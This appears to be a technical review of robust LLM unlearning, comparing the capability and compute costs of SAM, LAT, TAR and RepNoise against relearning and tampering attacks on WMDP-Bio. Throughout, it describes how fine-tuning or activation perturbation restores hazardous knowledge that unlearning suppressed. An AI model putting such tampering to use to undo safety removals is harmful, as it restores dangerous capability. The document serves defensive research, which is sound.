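# The capability and compute costs of unlearning methods built to withstand weight and activation perturbation

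## What does it mean for unlearning to survive perturbation, and what can it cost?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. The training data for large language models includes private data, copyrighted books and technical material that could help someone make a biological weapon. Training a new model without the offending texts is too expensive to repeat for every complaint. Unlearning is cheaper because it only trains the finished model a little more. But further training, even a little, or a small change to the model's internal signals can often restore much of what unlearning seemed to remove. Researchers have therefore built methods to withstand such changes, but these can reduce the model's ability, require a lot of computing power, or both.

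### The basic objective

Most methods start from two collections of text: a forget set, which represents the knowledge to remove, and a retain set, which represents the knowledge to keep. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, write the common objective as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \ell_f(\theta \mid D_f) + \lambda\,\ell_r(\theta \mid D_r)$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, and D_f and D_r for the forget and retain sets. The forget loss ℓ_f falls as the model gets worse on the forget set, the retain loss ℓ_r rises as the model gets worse on the retain set, and λ weights the retain loss. A large λ protects performance on the retain set but leaves more of the target in place. Some tradeoff between removal and damage therefore exists even without a robustness requirement.

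Methods differ mainly in the forget loss. GradDiff (gradient difference) raises the model's prediction error on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. MaxEnt (maximising entropy) pushes the model towards treating every possible next word as equally likely on forget texts. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) pushes activations, the signals that pass between a model's layers, in a random direction on forget texts and holds them near their original values on retain texts.

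Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Negative Preference Optimization* that training a model to maximise its error on the forget set soon reduced its usefulness to zero and its output to gibberish, because the error can grow without limit. In response, they developed negative preference optimisation (NPO). Preference optimisation normally trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. NPO uses only the worse answers, with the forget texts in that role, and each example has less effect on training as the model forgets it.

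### Why removed knowledge returns

These losses measure outputs, or in RMU's case activations at a few layers, on particular texts. They don't measure what the weights still encode, so a shallow adjustment that stops the knowledge from reaching the output can satisfy the objective as well as a deep one that erases it. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such suppression from true forgetting, which it defines as equivalence to a model retrained without the forget set. None of the method families it reviews achieves true forgetting.

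A small change to a model can undo unlearning that made only a shallow adjustment. A weight perturbation is any change to the model's parameters after unlearning, such as added noise, rounding to lower precision, pruning (setting some weights to zero) or further training. Researchers usually use further training, which they call a relearning test. Fan and colleagues used NPO to remove hazardous biology knowledge from a 7-billion-parameter model, then trained it for one pass on 20, 40 or 60 examples from the forget set. The model again gave harmful answers like those of the original model.

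Training on harmless examples can also restore some of the unlearned knowledge. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that a single training step on 64 harmless biology texts raised accuracy on hazardous-biology questions by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight unlearning methods they tested.

An activation perturbation changes a model's internal signals while it runs, without changing its weights. Che and colleagues computed an adjustment capped at a small size and added it at the model's fifth layer wherever it processed the standard instruction that opens each biology question.

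Robustness is how little of the removed knowledge returns under a perturbation of a specified type and strength. A model can withstand pruning but regain the knowledge after one step of training, so a claim of robustness means little unless it specifies the test.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested how much a better forget loss could help by giving a model a nearly perfect target to imitate. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English and a billion of Korean, with Korean as the knowledge to remove. The target was a reference model of the same design, which they call an oracle, trained on the English alone. A model that never saw the knowledge to be removed is the usual standard for real removal.

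They then trained the bilingual model to copy the filtered model's output probabilities on English and Korean text until the two models' probabilities nearly matched. They trained a freshly initialised network in the same way. Finally, they trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps at each of ten learning rates (the size of each training step) and recorded the fastest recovery.

The bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the filtered model at every learning rate, while the fresh network relearned it at close to the filtered model's pace. The bilingual model and the fresh network had copied the same teacher on the same texts, and both ended up behaving like it, so the difference must come from the bilingual model's starting weights. Copying the teacher had hidden the bilingual model's Korean without removing what the model needed to recover it. The same pattern appeared in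 a second version of the experiment, in which a 300-million-parameter model had to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

These models are tiny, and Korean made up half of the bilingual model's training data, so the relearning speeds should not carry over to a narrow hazard in a large model. But a model of any size can behave near-perfectly after unlearning and still relearn quickly. To be robust, a method has to act on the weights or activations. It might train against simulated attacks, move the weights further, or partly start again, as when distilling the model into a noised copy of itself. All of these can disturb more than the target or take more computation.

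### How researchers measure the damage

The usual test for hazardous knowledge is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) introduced its four-choice questions in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, which test knowledge closely related to dangerous information without revealing that information. Random guessing scores 25%, so successful unlearning should lower a model's accuracy to about that level. Much of the literature uses only the biology questions, WMDP-Bio.

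MMLU is the standard test of general capability. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. It has four-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law, so random guessing again scores 25%. Some papers add AGIEval, which Zhong, Cui and colleagues (2023) built from official exams such as the American SAT and the Chinese college entrance exam. Its 20 tasks mix multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank questions, so it has no single chance level.

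A model can do well on MMLU by picking the right letters, even if it can't write a coherent sentence. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, which tests written answers to 80 open-ended questions with follow-ups. A strong language model grades the answers from 1 to 10, and there is no chance level. When Li and colleagues applied an older unlearning method, LLMU, to a 7-billion-parameter model, its MT-Bench score fell from 7.33 to 1.00, the bottom of the scale, while its MMLU score fell from 58.5% to 45.2%. The MMLU score alone would suggest a damaged but usable model.

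Raw MMLU scores also understate losses, since a guesser gets the first 25 points for nothing. Above-chance retention corrects for this:

$$\text{above-chance retention} = \frac{\text{score after} - \text{chance}}{\text{score before} - \text{chance}}$$

If a model's MMLU score falls from 0.55 to 0.49, it keeps 89% of its raw score (0.49/0.55). Its margin above the chance score of 0.25 falls from 0.30 to 0.24, so it keeps 80% of that margin. The same calculation gives 60% for the LLMU case. This above-chance measure works for MMLU and WMDP, but not for AGIEval or MT-Bench, and it becomes unstable when the starting score is close to chance.

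### Four costs, and which of them robustness adds

Unlearning can lower both general capability and fluency, sometimes by very different amounts, as with LLMU. It can also remove neighbouring knowledge, meaning harmless material close in subject to the target. Li and colleagues' own method left college biology scores largely intact but sharply reduced those in introductory virology and computer security. Unlearning also takes compute. For instance, a method that simulates an attacker's training inside each of its own training steps must run the attacker's steps as well.

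Ordinary unlearning already does some damage to a model's capabilities, so only part of theeventual loss comes from making the unlearning robust. That part is the extra capability loss or compute compared with the same unlearning method without its robustness component. Measuring it requires a matched pair of models, one trained with the component and one without.

Che and colleagues report results for both RMU alone and RMU with latent adversarial training (LAT), which trains the model while an adversary perturbs its activations. The original model scored 0.64 on MMLU. The model trained with RMU alone scored 0.59, so it kept 87% of the original's above-chance score, and this drop is due to unlearning itself. With LAT the score was 0.60, so adding LAT caused no further loss on MMLU.

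But LAT did not improve robustness in this test. After the most effective weight or activation attack, WMDP-Bio accuracy recovered to 0.64 with LAT and only 0.57 without it. The comparison is imperfect because the team chose the checkpoint of each method that best balanced removal against usefulness before any attack, and the LAT checkpoint had removed less to begin with. Still, LAT's added cost of zero is not an advantage if it did not improve robustness.

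*Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) has a cleaner design because it adds a single stage, update-matched unlearning, to a 3-billion-parameter model already unlearned with RMU. After this stage, less of the targeted material returned under both harmful and harmless further training, on WMDP and on MUSE, a benchmark for removing copyrighted text. Retained knowledge and general usefulness fell slightly, beyond any loss from the original unlearning.

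### The tradeoff frontier

Each unlearned model can be plotted as a point, with robustness on one axis and retained capability on the other. The tradeoff frontier is the set of points that no other point beats on both. Suppose three hypothetical models are made from one original that scored 0.65 on WMDP-Bio and 0.55 on MMLU. Unlearning brings all three close to chance on WMDP-Bio, and all three then go through the same relearning test.

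| Invented model | WMDP-Bio after relearning | MMLU after unlearning | Above-chance MMLU kept | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.61 | 0.54 | 97% | Normal |
| B | 0.41 | 0.49 | 80% | Normal |
| C | 0.27 | 0.27 | 7% | Gibberish |

Model A is nearly undamaged but has little resistance to relearning. Model B loses a fifth of its above-chance MMLU score but resists relearning substantially better. A fourth model with 0.50 on WMDP-Bio and 0.45 on MMLU would fall off the frontier, because B beats it on both. Model C stays on the frontier because no model in the table resists relearning better, but it does so only because it can't answer multiple-choice questions on any subject, hazardous or not. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) object in *Distance Is Not Enough* that "a utility-collapsed model is not meaningfully robust".

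TAR (tamper attack resistance), which trains a model against simulated attempts to retrain it, is a real counterpart to Model C. In Che and colleagues' comparison of eight methods, it was by far the most robust. Its WMDP-Bio accuracy was 0.36 after the most effective weight or activation attack, while no other method kept it below 0.57. TAR scored 0.54 on MMLU, retaining 74% of the original model's above-chance accuracy, so on that test it would look like Model B. But its MT-Bench score, which the team divides by ten, was 0.12, against 0.78 for the original. The team concluded that TAR's resistance was unremarkable. Whether a model looks like B or C can therefore depend on which test is used to measure capability, and a frontier without a minimum for fluency is easy to misread.

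Making a model less useful does not guarantee that its forgetting will withstand further training, either. Chen and colleagues applied plain gradient ascent to a 1-billion-parameter model that had learned biographies of invented authors. Its usefulness score dropped to 0.20, compared with 0.60 for a model that never saw the forget texts. Further training on a mix of forget and retain texts restored usefulness to 0.60 and raised their measure of recoverable forget text from 0.09 to 0.40.

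Some papers combine robustness and general capability into one score. *Rethinking Supervision Targets for Multimodal LLM Unlearning* (2026), which studies models that take images as well as text, uses the harmonic mean, an average that falls when the two values are far apart. The most robust method in its comparison let only 8.79% of recovery attacks succeed, but its general capability was 35.12 out of 100. The harmonic mean is about 51, while a plain average would be 63. That penalty is sensible, but the combined score doesn't show how much capability was lost in exchange for robustness.

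Better methods also move the frontier. *RepSelect* (2026) reports resistance to relearning while keeping MMLU within 1–2% of the unmodified model's score, which would put it near A on capability and well above A on robustness. How far above depends on whether robustness is measured per token or per answer. On one of its datasets, the attacked model assigns each token of an unwanted answer a probability only 13% lower than the original model does. Over a 50-token answer, these reductions compound, leaving the full answer about a thousandth as probable as in the original model.

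## What does it cost to train against weight and activation perturbation?

Most robust unlearning methods simulate an attack during training and adjust the model until the attack has little effect. The extra compute this takes depends mainly on the number of steps in the simulated attack. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) uses a single step, LAT runs a short search over activations, and TAR runs 64 steps of fine-tuning. Representation noising (RepNoise) scrambles the model's activations on harmful text without simulating an attack.

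The number of gradients computed per update is a convenient measure for comparing how much compute these methods use. A gradient measures how much a small change in each weight would change the loss. Computing one takes a forward pass, which runs text through the model, and a backward pass, which works back from the loss to the weights and takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Plain unlearning needs two gradients per update, one on forget texts and one on retain texts.

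### SAM: one step of attack on the weights

Researchers first developed SAM to help models generalise to new data. It looks for weights at which the loss stays low even after a small change to them. Fan and colleagues applied this to the forget loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\rho}\;\ell_f(\theta+\delta\mid D_f)+\lambda\,\ell_r(\theta\mid D_r)$$

The inner maximisation models a relearning attack by finding the weight change δ, of length at most ρ, that undoes the most forgetting. The outer minimisation then searches for weights at which even this worst-case change undoes little of it.

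Finding the worst δ exactly would take a search of its own. But over a very short distance the loss is nearly a straight slope, and the steepest way up a slope is along its gradient. This gives a formula for δ:

$$\delta^*=\rho\,\frac{\nabla\ell_f(\theta)}{\|\nabla\ell_f(\theta)\|_2}$$

If a model had only two weights and a forget gradient of (3, 4), the gradient's length would be 5. With ρ at 0.01, the value Fan and colleagues used, δ would be (0.006, 0.008).

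Each SAM update first computes a forget gradient at the current weights, using it only to find the perturbation δ. It then shifts the weights by δ and computes a second forget gradient there. It computes the retain gradient at the original weights and updates those weights using the retain gradient and the second forget gradient. Each update therefore needs three gradients instead of two, or 1.5 times the compute when the forget and retain batches are the same size. If the retain batch were three times as large as the forget batch, the ratio would fall to 1.25, because SAM repeats only the forget gradient.

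The compute stays this low because the algorithm treats δ as a constant when it calculates the gradient of the SAM loss. Since δ depends on θ, an exact gradient would involve second derivatives, which take a lot of compute for a model with billions of weights.

For small ρ, the SAM loss is approximately ℓ_f(θ) + ρ‖∇ℓ_f(θ)‖, so SAM in effect penalises a steep forget loss. Fan and colleagues also tried four other ways of smoothing it:

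- **Random smoothing** replaces the worst-case δ with random noise and averages the forget loss over several draws. With the three draws they used, an update takes three forget gradients and one retain gradient.
- **Gradient penalty** adds ρ‖∇ℓ_f(θ)‖ to the loss explicitly. Its gradient contains a second derivative, but the difference between two forget gradients at nearby points can approximate it. If the distance between those points is ρ, the result is exactly SAM's update, at the same cost.
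- **Curvature regularisation** penalises the change in the forget gradient between θ and a nearby point. Differentiating that penalty requires second derivatives at both points. Approximating each by a further gradient brings the total to about four forget gradients and one retain gradient.
- **Weight averaging** takes the mean of several sets of weights from late in training. They started at step 100 of 125 and added a set every five steps. On top of plain unlearning this needs no extra gradients, though their formula describes averaging on top of SAM, which would need SAM's three.

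The table combines these counts with the team's relearning results for a 7-billion-parameter model unlearned with NPO. Before relearning, every version scored between 25% and 27% on WMDP-Bio.

| Method | Gradients per update | Work relative to plain NPO | WMDP-Bio after one pass on 20 forget examples | After three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain NPO | 2 | 1.0 | 43% | 63% |
| SAM | 3 | 1.5 | 30% | 41% |
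| Random smoothing | 4 | 2.0 | 35% | 58% |
| Gradient penalty | 3 | 1.5 | 39% | 57% |
| Curvature regularisation | about 5 | about 2.5 | 38% | 48% |
| Weight averaging | 2 | 1.0 | 31% | 57% |

Using more compute did not reliably make unlearning more robust. SAM resisted relearning best with a moderate amount of compute, while random smoothing used more and did worse. Weight averaging almost matched SAM against the weaker attack but fell well behind after three passes.

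The same 1.5-fold increase in compute improved robustness by different amounts depending on the unlearning method. After three passes, SAM lowered recovered accuracy from 64% to 47% for GradDiff but only from 64% to 59% for RMU. Fan and colleagues attribute RMU's smaller improvement to its updating only layers 5 to 7, whereas a relearning attack can change all 32 layers. Simulating the attack on layers 1 to 7 helped more than on layers 5 to 7 alone, but it took slightly more compute because the backward pass has to reach the first layer.

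Fan and colleagues report neither hardware nor running times, but *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (Fang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for a similar method. It used a SAM-style step to stop vision-language models from describing objects that aren't in the picture. Each training step took only 7% longer than the baseline on a 7-billion-parameter model, although adding a fourth gradient to the baseline's three loss terms should increase the work by about a third.

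Fang and colleagues say the difference is small because the extra pass reuses stored results from the image-processing part of the model and because the method trains only a small added module. A text-only model has no image processing to skip, so using SAM on all of its weights should raise compute by a factor closer to the 1.5 that the count suggests.

### LAT: a search over activations

In the version of LAT that Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, developed, the attack looks for the activation perturbation that makes the forget text most likely:

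$$\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon}\;-\log P(\text{forget text}\mid\text{activations}+\delta)$$

The method uses projected gradient descent to find the perturbation δ because no one-line formula gives a good answer. Each step computes how the loss changes with δ, moves δ in the direction that makes the forget text more likely, and shrinks δ back to the permitted size if it has grown too large. After the last step, the method holds δ fixed and updates the weights so that the model fails on the forget text despite the perturbation.

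With k search steps, each update takes k gradients for the attack, one for the forget loss and one for the retain loss. Plain unlearning needs only the last two, so the attack multiplies the work by (k + 2)/2. One search step, as in SAM, takes 1.5 times the work of plain unlearning, eight take five times and sixteen take nine times. The version built on gradient ascent also trains on ordinary instructions to keep the run stable, which adds another gradient.

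This count somewhat overstates the compute needed. A search step needs gradients only for the activations, so it can skip computing weight gradients in the backward pass. It can also skip the layers below the perturbation, since their output doesn't change during the search. The same attack can also be reused for several updates. In an experiment on removing knowledge of Harry Potter, Sheshadri and colleagues trained on 100 batches for four steps each. If one search were used for all four steps, the search compute per update would fall by three-quarters.

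With RMU, the formula can instead underestimate how much adding LAT multiplies the compute. RMU's loss depends on activations at an early layer, the seventh of 32 in the usual 7-billion-parameter model, so its passes can stop there. But the attack's loss depends on the model's next-word predictions, so every search step also has to run through the remaining layers.

Sheshadri and colleagues ran all their unlearning experiments on a single A100 or H100, Nvidia's data-centre chips, and each training run took less than 12 hours. In their test, relearning from two examples closed 60% of the gap to the original model's WMDP scores with LAT and 75% without it, a moderate gain in robustness. Che and colleagues found no such advantage when they used stronger attacks.

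One design uses less compute by updating the perturbation once per batch and carrying it over to the next, instead of starting a new search. *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation* (Tian and Zhou, 2026) does this with RMU. The method first trains scaling factors to find the attention heads (components that move information between words) that matter most for the forget texts, then alternates between updating the weights and updating a perturbation on those heads.

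Tian and Zhou's method needs about three gradients per batch, plus forward passes through a frozen copy of the original model. The preliminary search for attention heads takes additional compute. They report no hardware, running time or overhead. After fine-tuning on ten forget examples, WMDP-Bio accuracy was 33%, against 48% for plain RMU. After 50 examples, the figures were 58% and 64%, so most of the advantage was gone.

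### TAR: a fine-tuning run inside every update

SAM's single small step is a crude model of someone who fine-tunes a model for hundreds of steps. TAR simulates the fine-tuning itself. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, describe two nested loops. The inner loop copies an attacker by fine-tuning the current model for 64 steps, usually on forget texts. The outer loop then changes the original weights so that the same attack would work less well:

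$$\min_\theta\;\lambda_{TR}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\ell_{TR}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\ell_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here attack(θ) is the weights after the simulated fine-tuning, and ℓ_TR measures how much hazardous knowledge the attack has recovered. For hazardous knowledge, it applies the MaxEnt objective to the attacked model. An earlier approach raised the attacker's training loss, but Tamirisa and colleagues found that this blocked only the first few steps of the attack, after which the loss fell again.

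Differentiating through 64 steps of fine-tuning would take an enormous amount of compute. TAR avoids this with the same kind of shortcut as SAM. It computes a gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original weights, treating the change made by the attack as a constant.

Tamirisa and colleagues also want the model to withstand attacks of different lengths. Running a separate attack of every length from one to 64 steps would take 2,080 steps per update. They instead run one 64-step attack and treat its intermediate weights as the results of shorter attacks. They also measure ℓ_TR at only some of these points. If they measure it every fourth step, for example, an outer update takes 64 gradients for the attack, 16 for ℓ_TR and one for the retain loss. The total of 81 is about 40 times the work of a plain unlearning update.

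The team tested inner loops, which simulate an attack, of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, and then attacked each model for 1,000 steps. Models trained with longer loops resisted the attack for longer. An eight-step loop would need only 11 gradients per update at the same sampling rate.

TAR's robustness also depends on which attacks it simulates during training. Early versions failed when an attacker mixed harmless and harmful fine-tuning. With a similar attack added to the training mix, average WMDP-Bio accuracy across 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. Because TAR can draw different attacks at different updates, covering another attack need not lengthen each update.

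The team trained an 8-billion-parameter model on eight 80 GB A100s, using 750 outer updates for each hazardous subject. Their account of resource requirements doesn't include the running time.

### RepNoise: a noise target instead of an attack

RepNoise tries to remove the material that an attacker would build on. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, designed it to stop people from fine-tuning safety-trained models into harmful ones. Its loss has three parts:

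$$\ell_{\text{stability}}+\alpha\,\ell_{\text{noise}}-\beta\,\ell_{\text{ascent}}$$

The stability term is the usual training loss on harmless text. The ascent term makes the model worse at predicting harmful text. The noise term pushes the model's activations on harmful text towards random Gaussian noise. If the activations looked the same whatever the harmful input was, they would carry no information about it for later layers to use.

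RepNoise works layer by layer, comparing a sample of activations with a sample of noise using maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that measures how far apart two sets of samples are. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the aim is to suppress harmful information throughout the depth of the model.

The ascent and noise terms both use harmful text, so one pass over a batch can serve both. Adding a pass over harmless text brings the total to two gradients per update, the same as plain unlearning. Separate passes for each term would require three. Comparing activations with noise at every layer adds some arithmetic but no inner loop.

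Rosati and colleagues also tested the loss without its noise term. After their strongest attack, the harmfulness score was 0.77 without the noise term and 0.12 with it, compared with 0.73 for an undefended model. This large improvement for little compute did not hold up under other attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues put a RepNoise model through five fine-tuning attacks, after which an average of 74.5% of harmful requests succeeded, compared with 72.5% for an ordinary safety-trained model. The comparison is rough because the two models had different starting points, but it gives no sign of an advantage for RepNoise.

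### From cost per update to cost per run

To see how these counts add up, suppose that every method unlearns an 8-billion-parameter model and that each gradient uses 64 texts of 256 tokens. Plain NPO and SAM run for 125 updates, as in Fan and colleagues' experiments, and TAR runs for 750. Suppose also that RepNoise and LAT run for 125 updates, and that LAT uses eight search steps.

Computing a gradient takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, or 7.9 × 10¹⁴ operations here. An A100 running at 40% of its rated speed would take about 6.3 seconds to do this.

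| Method | Gradients per update | Updates | Total gradients | Estimated time on one A100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain NPO | 2 | 125 | 250 | 26 minutes |
| RepNoise | 2–3 | 125 | 250–375 | 26–39 minutes |
| SAM | 3 | 125 | 375 | 39 minutes |
| LAT | 10 | 125 | 1,250 | 2.2 hours |
| TAR | 81 | 750 | 60,750 | 106 hours |

The methods rank in the same order per update and per run. TAR computes about 40 times as many gradients as plain NPO per update, but 243 times as many per run because it also makes six times as many updates. When Tamirisa and colleagues used TAR to protect a model's refusals rather than to remove knowledge, they ran only 100 outer updates, and by the same count that would take 8,100 gradients.

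Run length can also affect compute more than the choice of a robust method does. Tamirisa and colleagues trained several non-robust baselines for 600 updates each. At two gradients per update, each run takes 1,200 gradients, more than three times as many as the SAM run in the table.

A method that multiplies training compute many times can still be inexpensive in dollars. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, SAM's extra 13 minutes would cost less than 50 cents, and the whole TAR run about $210. Pretraining a model of the same size on a trillion tokens would take about a thousand times as much arithmetic as the TAR run, so TAR's compute is a minor expense at this scale for a developer who can afford pretraining. It is a larger obstacle for academic groups. With the same settings, a model 100 times larger would need more than 10,000 chip-hours.

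These times are rough, and the TAR figure is probably too low because it leaves out the time eight chips spend exchanging data. Counting passes can give a misleading comparison of compute even within one paper. Sheshadri and colleagues compared LAT with R2D2, which trains a model to refuse harmful requests by searching for adversarial prompts. R2D2 used over 700 times as many passes as LAT but only about 36 times as many chip-hours, because the pass count doesn't account for how many passes the hardware could run in parallel.

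### Memory and tuning

Memory can limit a method before computing time does. SAM has to store either δ or the original weights while it computes the shifted gradient. For a 7-billion-parameter model at 16-bit precision, this takes about 14 gigabytes. Weight averaging needs a similar amount for its running mean, but can keep it in CPU memory because the method updates it only every few steps.

LAT's perturbations take up far less memory, about 0.13 gigabytes for 16 texts of 256 tokens, with four perturbed layers and 4,096 activations per token at each layer. This helps explain why LAT fits on one chip.

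TAR needs far more memory. Its inner and outer loops each have an optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes. A common type stores two extra numbers for every weight, which takes 64 gigabytes per optimiser for 8 billion weights at 32-bit precision. Tamirisa and colleagues move the outer optimiser's numbers off the chips while the inner loop runs, and create a new inner optimiser for every attack. They also add each ℓ_TR gradient to a running total, because the intermediate results of all the forward passes would not fit in memory at once. They list the overhead of scaling to larger models as a limitation.

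None of these figures includes tuning, which may be the largest uncounted use of compute for the methods that otherwise need little. Fan and colleagues searched over values of ρ between 0.001 and 0.1, and found that values too small gave little protection while values too large interfered with unlearning. Sheshadri and colleagues searched for the size of LAT's perturbation in every experiment, and found that the choice of layers and data also mattered. Trying five values of ρ would raise SAM's total from 375 gradients to 1,875, or 7.5 times as many as one plain NPO run. Five full TAR runs would take about 530 chip-hours.

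## How much general capability and fluency do robust methods lose?

Any loss of capability affects everyone who later uses the model, while the developer pays for the compute only once. Researchers who introduce a method usually measure this loss with a model, dataset and attacks they chose themselves. Che and colleagues' comparison is more useful here because they applied eight methods to one model and attacked every resulting model in the same way.

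### Eight methods on one model

Che and colleagues removed hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's 2024 chat model. They ran each method on the same 1,600 forget texts, with up to 1,600 Wikipedia extracts as the retain set. They tested GradDiff, RMU, RMU with LAT, RepNoise, TAR and three other methods. Representation rerouting (RR) pushes activations on harmful text to a right angle from their original direction. ELM (erasure of language memory) changes how likely the model is to produce text about the target, and PB&J (pullback and project) projects activations.

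They then ran eleven attacks on every model. Five changed only the prompt, two perturbed the model's activations, one pruned its weights, and three fine-tuned it for at most 16 steps on at most 128 examples. The table gives the WMDP-Bio score after the most effective of the six attacks that tampered with the model itself. MT-Bench scores are divided by ten, so the lowest possible score is 0.10.

| Method | WMDP-Bio before attack | WMDP-Bio after worst tampering | MMLU | Above-chance MMLU kept | AGIEval | MT-Bench |
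|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 100% | 0.41 | 0.78 |
| GradDiff | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 69% | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 87% | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| RMU with LAT | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 90% | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| RepNoise | 0.29 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 87% | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 87% | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| RR | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 92% | 0.44 | 0.76 |
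| TAR | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 74% | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| PB&J | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 97% | 0.40 | 0.78 |

TAR's strong resistance came with an almost total loss of fluency, and careless training by Che and colleagues probably doesn't explain that loss. They tested nine TAR models, eight of their own checkpoints and the one TAR's developers released. They chose the best by a score in which MT-Bench makes up half of the capability component. The released model apparently did no better.

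Six of the other seven methods stayed fluent, with MT-Bench scores of at least 0.68, and kept at least 87% of their above-chance MMLU accuracy. Tampering restored more than 30 percentage points of WMDP-Bio accuracy in all six. RMU resisted tampering best of the six and was the least fluent, which suggests a tradeoff between resistance and fluency, but the pattern is weak because PB&J lost no fluency and still resisted slightly better than RR and ELM.

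Adding LAT to RMU also made little difference on the other capability tests, raising the MT-Bench score by 0.03 and lowering the AGIEval score by 0.03. The strongest attack raised the WMDP-Bio score by 0.31 without LAT and by 0.32 with it.

### How much the ranking depends on fluency

Che and colleagues combine removal and damage into an unlearning score. For an original model M and an unlearned model M′, it is

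$$S=\frac{\big[\text{WMDP}(M)-\text{WMDP}(M')\big]-\big[U(M)-U(M')\big]}{\text{WMDP}(M)-0.25}$$

The first bracket is the drop in hazardous knowledge, and the second is the drop in usefulness. U is a weighted average of MMLU (25%), AGIEval (25%) and MT-Bench (50%). Dividing by the original model's margin over random guessing means that a model scores 1 if its WMDP-Bio accuracy falls to chance and U does not drop.

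TAR reduced hazardous knowledge, measured by WMDP-Bio, from 0.70 to 0.28. It also reduced usefulness from 0.6525 to 0.2725, and MT-Bench accounts for 0.33 of that 0.38 drop. Its score is therefore (0.42 − 0.38)/0.45, or 0.09. RR reduced hazardous knowledge by 0.44 and usefulness by 0.01, so its score is (0.44 − 0.01)/0.45, or 0.96.

If MMLU were the only measure of usefulness, TAR's loss would be 0.10 instead of 0.38, and its score would be 0.32/0.45, or 0.71, close to the published 0.73 for RMU with LAT. A paper that tested only multiple-choice questions could therefore present this TAR model as a respectable result.

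The published score also doesn't measure robustness, because it uses WMDP-Bio accuracy before any attack. ELM scores 0.95 even though tampering fully restored its hazardous knowledge. The next table recalculates the score using accuracy after the worst tampering.

| Method | Published score | MMLU only | Published weights, after tampering | MMLU only, after tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
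| ELM | 0.95 | 0.91 | −0.09 | −0.13 |
| PB&J | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| RMU | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| TAR | 0.09 | 0.71 | −0.09 | 0.53 |

After tampering, TAR is far ahead of the other four methods if fluency is ignored, but level with the worst of them if it is counted. TAR would overtake RMU if MT-Bench had less than about 27% of the weight and MMLU and AGIEval split the rest equally. No choice of weights really settles the comparison, though, because a chat model that can't hold a conversation is of little use whatever it scores on MMLU and AGIEval.

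### What TAR's developers measured

Tamirisa and colleagues found a similar loss on multiple-choice questions. Accuracy on MMLU subjects unrelated to the target fell from 67.3% to 54.7% when they removed biology knowledge, from 68.2% to 56.5% for chemistry and from 68.2% to 60.7% for cybersecurity, an average loss of 10.6 points. The four non-robust methods they compared for biology lowered accuracy on the unrelated subjects by 1.5 to 2.3 points, but further training then brought the models' WMDP-Bio accuracy back above 61%.

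"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" did not test conversation in its unlearned models. It used MT-Bench only for the version of TAR that protects a model's refusals, where the score fell from 8.1 to 6.3. That version received much less of the same training. It ran for 100 updates instead of 750, put a weight of 0.1 instead of 3 or 4 on resisting the attack, and ended with 100 extra steps of ordinary instruction training to repair the damage. TAR's method can therefore leave a model able to converse. But this lighter version also protected less. After fine-tuning attacks, 63.9% of harmful requests succeeded, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

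Two further experiments separate the cost of unlearning from the added cost of robustness. TAR first applies a safeguard that maps activations on hazardous text to random noise, then trains the resulting model against simulated attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues removed each stage in turn and, in a separate experiment, varied the weight that training gives to resisting the attack. All figures are for biology, and the last column averages 26 attacks.

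| Version | Retained MMLU | WMDP-Bio before attack | WMDP-Bio after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Initial safeguard only | 59.7% | 27.3% | 61.6% |
| Both stages, weight 1 | 62.5% | 29.3% | 39.9% |
| Both stages, weight 4 (standard TAR) | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Attack training only | 62.5% | 47.3% | 35.5% |

Standard TAR lost 12.6 points of MMLU. The initial safeguard accounts for 7.6 of them but added almost no robustness, so robustness accounts for only the other 5.0, lost during attack training. RMU reached similar accuracy on WMDP-Bio while losing 1.5 points of MMLU. If attack training worked as well from an RMU starting point, the total loss might fall to about 6.5 points.

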